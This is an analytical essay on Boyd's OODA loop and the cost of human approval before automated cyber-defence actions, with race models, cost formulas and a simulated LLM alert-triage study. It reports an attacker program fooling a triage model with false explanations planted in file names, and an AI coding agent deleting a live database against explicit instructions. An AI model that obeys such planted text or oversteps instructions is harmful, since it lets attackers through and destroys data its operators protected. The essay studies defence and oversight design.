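Boyd started from air combat. American F-86 pilots did well against the MiG-15 in Korea. According to *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), he credited their training, a cockpit with a clear view, and the aircraft's ability to switch quickly from one manoeuvre to another. He gave the same explanation when the F-16 prototype easily beat a rival that his energy calculations had rated about equal.

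Boyd then applied the idea to war in general. In slides published after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), he advises operating at a faster tempo than the enemy or, "better yet", getting inside the enemy's loop. By the time the enemy has worked out what is happening, the situation has changed, so the enemy keeps reacting too much or too little. Boyd wanted both to shorten his own side's time and to lengthen the opponent's.

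A defender can mislead an attacker without deciding any faster. Suppose an attacker with an accounts clerk's password finds a decoy file server and spends 20 minutes copying worthless files. The duty manager still takes five minutes to approve isolating the compromised laptop, but the attacker is now acting on false information about the network.

Boyd considered orientation the most important step. It is how people make sense of what they observe, using their culture, experience and new information. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* says Boyd still described the loop as a simple sequence in 1989. In the final diagram, from the mid-1990s, he added feedback between the steps and a path labelled "implicit guidance and control", which leads from orientation straight to action. An experienced analyst follows that path when isolating a familiar infection on sight, but can't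 do so if every action needs approval.

Speed was also only one of four qualities Boyd looked for, along with variety, initiative and harmony (the parts of a force working together). An opponent can learn to cope with a fast response that never varies, as the attacker did against Boboila and colleagues' rule-based defender.

Several writers complain that Boyd's followers kept his emphasis on speed and dropped the rest of his ideas. TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) makes this complaint about security vendors. Tremblay's *Shaping and Adapting* makes it about the US Marine Corps, which Tremblay thought had come to value absolute speed over speed relative to the opponent. Small Wars Journal's *OODA Loops in Cyberspace* says the loop isn't about making faster decisions at all, but that overcorrects, since Boyd explicitly calls for a faster tempo in his slides.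 Frans Osinga, a retired Dutch air force officer who wrote his doctoral dissertation on Boyd, concedes that the popular reading is incomplete rather than wrong.

### How good was the evidence?

Boyd's slides open with three examples: the German defeat of France in 1940, the F-86 against the MiG-15, and an Israeli raid in 1976. A long survey of military history follows, going back to Sun Tzu. In all three examples the side Boyd considered quicker won, but each victory has other possible causes. By Boyd's own account, the F-86 pilots also had better training and a better view.

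Osinga, who admires Boyd, accepts much of the criticism. Boyd relied on secondary sources, chose historical examples that fit a pattern he had already seen in air combat, and never tested the idea as a hypothesis. He left out naval and nuclear war. But he did discuss campaigns in which fast-moving attacks failed, and how defenders countered them.

A fair test would have to establish which side had the faster cycle before looking at who won, but Boyd gave no method for timing a cycle. Without one, a supporter can explain away any contrary result by saying that a faster side that lost oriented badly, or that a slower side that won must have confused its opponent.

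It is also unclear whose cycle to time. Jim Storr, a former infantry officer, argues that OODA loops don't exist because real commands make many decisions at once, at several levels. Brown and Osinga point out that Boyd gave each level its own loop, with slower cycles higher up. This makes Boyd's description more realistic but his theory harder to test. It also suggests that a manager can think more slowly than an analyst without causing a problem, as long as the analyst doesn't have to stop and wait for the manager.

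### Attacks at computational speed

Kallberg and Cook (2017), in *The Unfitness of Traditional Military Thinking in Cyber*, argue that conflict at computational speed leaves no time for "meaningful strategic leadership". Jan Kallberg applied this argument to Boyd's OODA loop in a 2020 article for C4ISRNET. He argued that the loop was close to losing its value for cybersecurity because defenders who observe, assess, decide and then act will take too long.

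Kallberg proposes authorizing responses in advance, as governments did in the Cold War when missiles cut the time for a decision from days to minutes. Software would carry out the quick moves, while people would still make the larger operational decisions. He admits that this has weaknesses. Planners write scenarios only for the attacks they can imagine, and they may be sure that part of the network is safe when it isn't. Attackers can also probe a network to learn which actions trigger the prepared response.

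The Cipher Brief essay adds figures from the Zero Day Clock, an industry project that tracks the average time from a software flaw's disclosure to its first observed use in an attack. That average fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the project expects it to fall below a minute by 2028. But these figures cover only the time before the attacker gets in.

Boyd thought orientation was the step that most needed to be right, which is far from the essay's assumption that AI can reduce observing and orienting to almost nothing. In the simulation described at the start, the automatic policy was much faster than human review but succeeded in containing far fewer attacks, partly because it dismissed some real ones as harmless.

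However, a human decision improves orientation only if the person can judge the proposal. The essay describes a Microsoft programme in which American "digital escorts" entered code changes for engineers in China who maintained US government systems. The escorts often didn't understand the changes, so their step mostly added delay.

### Attackers who wait

An attack can take weeks to finish even if computers run each step in milliseconds, because some steps depend on things the attacker can't hurry. ALSSA, a US military publisher of guidance for the armed services, gives the example of making an enemy's phone battery explode. The attackers would have to know the phone's make and model and already have access to its software. ALSSA compares this preparation with that for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, which the troops rehearsed for weeks on a full-sized copy of the compound.

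Attackers may also have to search. JadePuffer, for example, mapped its victim's systems in Azure for hours before the worst of the destruction. Others wait to stay hidden. FireEye, the security company that discovered the SolarWinds espionage campaign in 2020, reported that the campaign's malware lay dormant for up to two weeks before it accepted commands. Moving fast can also expose an attacker, as it would by setting off the login alarm in Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system. Kallberg's argument therefore fits the last stage of many attacks better than the whole attack.

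No one has measured which side has the faster tempo overall, either. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reviews research on AI agents that can hack, along with the first public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion and of three incidents at Anthropic. It concludes that those accounts establish no measured advantage for offence or defence, because there is no common measure of tempo and no human-paced baseline. OpenAI's fuller timeline, published the next month, shows the agents well ahead of the defenders, but it covers a single intrusion in which approval apparently played little part.

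### A race between two clocks

A simple model shows how much a faster cycle should help. Let the attacker need a minutes on average and the defender d minutes. Suppose that the two times are independent and exponential, which means that each side is as likely to finish in the next minute as in any earlier one, however long it has been working. At any moment the attacker's chance of finishing is proportional to 1/a and the defender's to 1/d, so the attacker finishes first with probability

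(1/a) / (1/a + 1/d) = d / (a + d).

CrowdStrike's average breakout time gives a = 29. The clerk's company has d = 31 with approval and d = 26 without it. Removing approval lowers the attacker's chance of winning from 52 to 47 per cent, so it changes the result in about one in 23 intrusions.

In the original example, the times were fixed, and approval determined the outcome because 29 minutes fell inside the pivotal window. Between these extremes, the effect depends on how much the times vary. The middle rows of the table assume both times follow a bell curve.

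| Variation in both times | Attacker first, with approval | Attacker first, without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 52% | 47% |
| Standard deviation of 10 min | 56% | 42% |
| Standard deviation of 3 min | 68% | 24% |
| None | 100% | 0% |

A five-minute approval delay matters most when both sides take a predictable amount of time and are closely matched in speed. Detection time is probably closer to the exponential case, since an alarm may catch an intruder early or late, whereas a phone call to a manager who is awake takes about the same time each night.

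The exponential formula depends only on the ratio of d to a, which supports Tremblay's emphasis on relative speed. If both sides become ten times faster, the attacker's chance stays at 52 per cent. But approval may not speed up with everything else. If the attacker needs 2.9 minutes and the company needs 2.6 plus the manager's usual five for approval, the attacker wins 72 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent without approval. This is the strongest case for the Cipher Brief argument, and it requires both the attack and the rest of the defence to take under three minutes.

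Boyd also advised lengthening the opponent's time. By the same ratio, delaying the attacker by about five and a half minutes lowers the attacker's chance of success as much as removing the five-minute approval does. A decoy might cause that delay, and human approvers could still refuse a mistaken isolation.

The attacker's speed and the defender's speed are rarely independent in practice. An attacker who doubles the pace usually makes more noise. If that noise halves the defender's response time, the ratio between their times is unchanged and the attacker gains no advantage from moving faster.

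### One step or many

If the harm comes in one irreversible step, such as the theft of a master password, all that matters is who finishes first. A defender who is a minute late loses as much as one who is a day late, and being faster in later cycles can't undo the theft. The expected loss is therefore proportional to the attacker's chance of finishing first, and removing human approval reduces that loss by 8.5 per cent.

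Speed is worth more when the damage keeps growing until the defender acts, as it does when an attacker deletes files one after another. In the exponential model, an attacker who finishes first gets another d minutes on average before the defender responds. The expected time for doing damage is therefore

d² / (a + d).

This comes to 16.0 minutes with approval and 12.3 without, a reduction of 23 per cent.

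An attacker who needs several steps has to stay ahead of the defender through all of them. With n steps that take a minutes each on average, the chance of completing them all first is

(d / (a + d))ⁿ.

When an attack takes five steps of 29 minutes each, it succeeds 3.7 per cent of the time if the defence waits for human approval and 2.4 per cent if it doesn't. Removing approval therefore prevents more than a third of the successful attacks, but few attacks succeed even with approval.

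Extra steps protect the defender mainly because they take time. If an AI agent gets through all five steps in an average of 29 minutes, it succeeds 42 per cent of the time when the defender needs human approval and 37 per cent when it doesn't, close to the figures for a single step.

### Taking control again and again

Attackers and defenders often fight over the same account or server for months, whereas a race ends when one side finishes. *FlipIt*, published in 2013 by Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest, models such contests as a game in which two players compete for control of one resource. Either player can take control at any moment by making a move, such as a defender resetting a password or an attacker stealing the new one. Neither sees who holds the resource until making a move. Each player's score is the time spent in control minus a penalty for each move.

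Suppose that both players move at regular intervals and neither knows the other's timetable. The slower player then holds the resource for a share of the time equal to

faster player's interval / (2 × slower player's interval).

If the company resets a password every 10 days and the attacker steals it every 30, the attacker has control for 10/60, or 17 per cent, of the time. If both move at random instead, with average gaps of a for the attacker and d for the company, the attacker's share is d/(a + d), which is also the attacker's chance of winning the race.

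How often each side moves matters here, but a delay before each move may not. If resets are due every ten days and the manager takes five minutes to approve each one, they come five minutes late but are still ten days apart, so the attacker gains almost nothing. In a faster contest, the same wait can hurt the defender. If both sides retake an account every ten minutes, each holds it half the time. If waiting for approval stretches the defender's interval to 15 minutes, the defender's share falls to a third.

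The defender can also win by making attacks unprofitable. With password resets every ten days, each theft gives the attacker five days of control on average. If a theft costs more than five days of control is worth, the attacker does better to give up. More frequent resets lower that limit, but each reset also burdens the defender, even if only because some employees forget their new passwords.

FlipIt is a poor model of spying because its players gain only from controlling the resource. A thief who copies the customer database in the first hour still has the data after losing the password on the tenth day.

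Boyd would have recognized the weakness of a regular timetable, which is that an attacker who learns when the last reset took place can steal the new password immediately afterwards and keep it for almost the full ten days instead of an average of five. Resets at random times prevent this. A manager can approve the random schedule once, in advance. Approving each reset separately would probably bring back a pattern, since most approvals would come during office hours.

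## When is waiting for approval worth its cost?

An approval step gives the attacker time, but it also gives someone a chance to stop the defender from isolating a harmless machine. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how likely each harm is and how severe it would be.

### The cost comparison

Suppose that a security tool proposes isolating a company's payroll server. Let p be the chance that the attack is real and L the loss for each minute that a real attack continues. Let W be the cost of wrongful containment, a defensive action against something harmless, and c the share of wrongful actions that a reviewer catches. If the review takes A minutes, waiting for it pays when

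(1 − p)cW > pLA.

The left side is the expected harm that review prevents. Review prevents harm only if the alert is false and the reviewer notices. The right side is the expected loss during the wait, which occurs only if the alert is real. The table uses invented but plausible figures, with W at $50,000, c at 0.8, L at $2,000 and A at 10.

| Chance that the attack is real | Harm prevented by review | Harm during the wait | Better choice |
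|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4,000 | $18,000 | Act at once |
| 30% | $28,000 | $6,000 | Wait |

With these figures, the two sides are equal when the chance of a real attack is 67 per cent. Rearranging the formula gives the longest wait worth accepting:

A = ((1 − p)/p) × (cW/L).

The second factor is 20 minutes here, so the company should wait at most 2.2 minutes when the chance is 90 per cent and 47 minutes when it is 30 per cent. By the earlier estimate, an approver who is already watching takes between 13 seconds and 5.5 minutes, and one who has to be paged takes at least six minutes. So at 90 per cent it may be worth asking an approver who is already watching, but not paging one.

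The company needs a reasonable value for p, and the tool's own confidence may not provide one. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, several small language models trained to judge security alerts reported 90 per cent confidence in every answer. Two commercial models had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.25. The tool's record is probably a better guide. If 90 of its last 100 proposals to isolate a server were right, p is about 0.9.

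The formula also assumes that losses grow steadily. If the harm comes in one step, such as the theft of a master password, LA should be replaced by the cost of that step times the chance that the wait lets the attacker complete it. In the exponential race between the accounts clerk's company and its attacker, a five-minute wait changed the result in about one intrusion in 23. If the attacker's success would cost $500,000, the wait costs an average of about $22,000 per real attack.

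### Rejecting a real attack

Reviewers can also refuse to act against a real attack. Let m be the share of real attacks they reject and H the further loss after a rejection. Waiting now pays only if

(1 − p)cW > pLA + pmH.

Suppose a rejected attack continues for another eight hours, so H is $960,000. In the 30 per cent case, a reviewer who rejects 5 per cent of real attacks raises the cost of review from $6,000 to $20,400, which is less than the $28,000 it saves. If the reviewer rejects 10 per cent, the cost rises to $34,800 and the company should act at once.

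The 90 per cent case leaves much less room for error. Even a reviewer who answered instantly would be worth consulting only if they dismissed fewer than one real attack in 216. A reviewer's mistakes can therefore do far more harm than the delay. H would be smaller if further alarms soon made the reviewer reconsider, but that doesn't always happen. After OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping a test in June 2026, the agents continued for eight days.

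### Automatic containment of 73 attacks

Software can dismiss real attacks too, as it did in the simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. The simulated company had 200 employees and a network modelled on public descriptions of Google's. Over a day and a half, it faced 73 attacks alongside harmless activity that looked similar, such as engineers using emergency access during an outage. Detection software combined weak warning signs into 114 alerts, which covered 39 of the attacks. No alert covered the other 34, so no approval policy could have helped with them.

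A language model judged whether each alert was malicious, benign or in need of review. The simulation then compared three ways of responding.

| Policy | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Human reviews a day | Automatic actions a day | Wrongful automatic actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 min | 76 | None | None |
| The model acts at 80% confidence | 17 | 8.9 min | 6 | 16 | 2 |
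| The model acts at 95% confidence | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | 14 | 1.3 |

Under the 80 per cent policy, the model could also close alerts without a person seeing them. Its wrongful actions included isolating an engineer during an incident, when the company may have needed that engineer most.

The slower policy stopped more attacks because a person looked at the alerts that the model would have closed. Once a model has closed every alert about an attack, its speed no longer helps. In a separate test on the same 73 attacks, two models closed every alert for 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks. The human policy stopped 15 more attacks than the automatic one, so these closures could account for most or all of the difference.

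The times are less informative than the counts. The paper says only that the human delays came from a "working-hours distribution", without giving its average or explaining what happened at night. The 28.7-minute median therefore depends on an assumption about reviewers, not a measurement of them. The two medians also cover different sets of attacks, and the 17 that the automatic policy contained may have been the easier ones. The model's decision took only seconds of the 8.9 minutes, while detection took a median of about four minutes.

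The paper doesn't describe the simulated reviewers making mistakes or getting tired. At five minutes each, 76 reviews would take one analyst more than six hours a day. The human policy also left seven detected attacks uncontained, and the paper doesn't explain why.

Treating the medians as averages gives a rough comparison of the damage. The 32 attacks contained under human review ran for about 918 minutes in total, compared with 151 minutes for the 17 contained automatically. Human review allowed 767 more minutes of attack but contained 15 more attacks, or one for every 51 extra minutes. It was the better policy if an uncontained attack would do more than 51 minutes' worth of damage, as an attacker who stays for weeks probably would. The typical response under either policy would come too late for an attack that is over in seven minutes, like the destruction in Azure.

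A company could keep much of the speed by letting software isolate machines but not dismiss alerts. The paper did not simulate that policy, but it tested limits on which alerts a model could close. In a system with better detection software, the highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only at 90 per cent confidence or more. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and the best model cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any of the detected attacks. In three new periods, its closures lost four attacks.

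Attackers can also trick a model into rejecting a real alert. Another program, playing the attacker, put false explanations in text an attacker controls, such as a file name suggesting that engineers had authorized an urgent repair. It was given only the model's verdict after each attempt before trying again. Within eight attempts, it fooled the cheaper commercial model in 56 per cent of the cases the model had not already closed. A human reviewer might believe the same story, but could also phone the engineers to check.

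The simulated company faced far more attacks than a real one of its size would, which made automatic action look safer. The model took 14 correct actions and two wrongful ones a day. With the payroll server's costs, that ratio would justify waiting at most 2.9 minutes for review. If attacks were ten times rarer and the number of wrongful actions stayed the same, that limit would rise to 29 minutes, about as long as the human policy took.

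### Reversible mistakes

The cost of wrongful containment depends heavily on how quickly someone can undo it. Suppose isolating the payroll server costs the company $500 a minute and a mistake normally lasts 100 minutes, which gives the $50,000 used above. If the company could restore the server in ten minutes, the cost would fall to $5,000, and the longest worthwhile wait in the 90 per cent case would fall from 2.2 minutes to 13 seconds.

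If an action is reversible, the company can also isolate the server first and review the decision afterwards, much as software halts trading on some exchanges and people handle the restart. If the review takes ten minutes, a mistake costs $5,000 when the reviewer catches it and still costs $50,000 when the reviewer misses it. The table gives the expected cost of each policy, excluding the damage a real attack does before anyone can act.

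| Policy | Attack 90% likely | Attack 30% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Review for ten minutes, then isolate | $19,000 | $13,000 |
| Isolate at once, without review | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Isolate at once, then review for ten minutes | $1,400 | $9,800 |

Isolating first is the cheapest policy in both cases, though its cost would rise if a reviewer wrongly reconnected a compromised server. It loses this advantage if disconnection does immediate harm. For example, if the server controlled a production line and disconnecting it ruined a $50,000 batch, a later review could not save the batch, and waiting would be the cheapest policy in the 30 per cent case.

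Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important of five criteria for deciding how much software may do alone. The others are how much harm a mistake would do, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the information behind the decision. Under these criteria, software may block an address by itself if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a production machine only if the company has tested a way to restore it automatically; otherwise a person must approve the isolation.

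The test matters because a company can easily overestimate its ability to undo a mistake. Ghanem cites an AI coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025 despite an explicit instruction to make no changes. The data survived because the platform could restore it from a snapshot.

### Scope and the CrowdStrike outage

A mistake costs more when the action affects many machines. If wrongly isolating one laptop costs $60 in lost work, a faulty rule that isolates 1,000 laptops costs $60,000.

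Blocking one network address can disconnect more people than expected. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that many users of a college network may share an address. The software it describes checks a list of protected addresses when it processes an alert and again just before it blocks anything, and it sets a time limit on each block. It can act immediately on high-risk events if policy permits, refers medium-risk events to a person, and only monitors low-risk ones. Laboratory tests confirmed that the software sorted events as intended, but did not establish whether the sorting led to good decisions.

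A security update can reach far more machines than any single isolation. CrowdStrike released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect information about possible new attack techniques, according to its *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2024). The update crashed Windows computers. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

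The mistake was also hard to undo. According to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices, Microsoft collaborates with Amazon and Google*, each machine had to be started in safe mode and the faulty file deleted. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* adds that staff had to do this by hand on every computer unless their company could automate it. At 15 minutes a machine, repairing all 8.5 million would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work for one person. Many systems were back within hours, but Windows sensors returned to about 99 per cent of their usual number only on 29 July, ten days after the update, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024).

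CrowdStrike (2024) defends frequent updates as a way for security products to adapt quickly to new threats. This update, however, was meant to gather information, not to stop a known attack in progress. L was therefore probably close to zero, and a delay of several hours would have done little harm.

A manager's approval might not have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, though. According to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering CrowdStrike post-mortem suggests testing lessons learned the hard way*, the company relied on an automated validator to approve such updates instead of testing how they ran on machines. A manager who saw that the update had passed would probably have approved it too. Installing it on a few Windows computers first would have been a much better use of the delay. Releasing the update to 1,000 customers' machines and watching them before continuing could have limited the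 crashes to those machines. The company has since promised more thorough testing and deployment, and more control for customers over when they receive updates.

Gradual release gives an attack more time to spread. A filter against the Slammer worm would have needed to reach networks within about two minutes, which leaves little time to watch a test group. The outage is an extreme case, so it is a poor estimate of W for isolating one laptop. It is more useful as a warning to anyone planning to let software change every machine in a company at once.

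### Approval at high volume

Reviewers are likely to catch a smaller share of mistakes as requests pile up. The consultancy Thoughtworks argues that someone who reviews 10 AI outputs a day can read closely and object, while someone who faces 100,000 will approve whatever arrives. In an eight-hour day, the first reviewer has 48 minutes for each output and the second has about 0.3 seconds. The article is an opinion piece and gives no data on the volume between those extremes at which careful review breaks down. Automation bias could make reviewers unreliable well before they run out of time.

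In the 30 per cent case, a ten-minute review has to catch at least 17 per cent of wrongful actions to justify the delay, even if the reviewer never rejects a real attack. In the 90 per cent case, even catching every mistake would not justify the delay. An approval step that has become a formality therefore adds delay without preventing much harm, and it may lead managers to believe that someone is checking.

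Under Ghanem's action envelope, people review a sample of the software's actions afterwards instead of approving each one. A reviewer can spend 24 minutes on each action when checking 20 of the day's 500, but less than a minute on each when approving all 500. The longer review may reveal a faulty rule that caused dozens of mistakes, although some of them will already have harmed the company. Ghanem predicts that sampling would catch more errors overall than approving every action, but presents this as an untested hypothesis. The prediction would be wrong if reviewers kept catching the same share of errors as their workload grew.

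A company can test its reviewers by mixing requests it knows are wrong into their normal work, with a safeguard that stops the software from carrying them out. If a reviewer catches 2 of 20, c is about 0.1, which is too low to justify a ten-minute wait even when the chance of a real attack is only 30 per cent.
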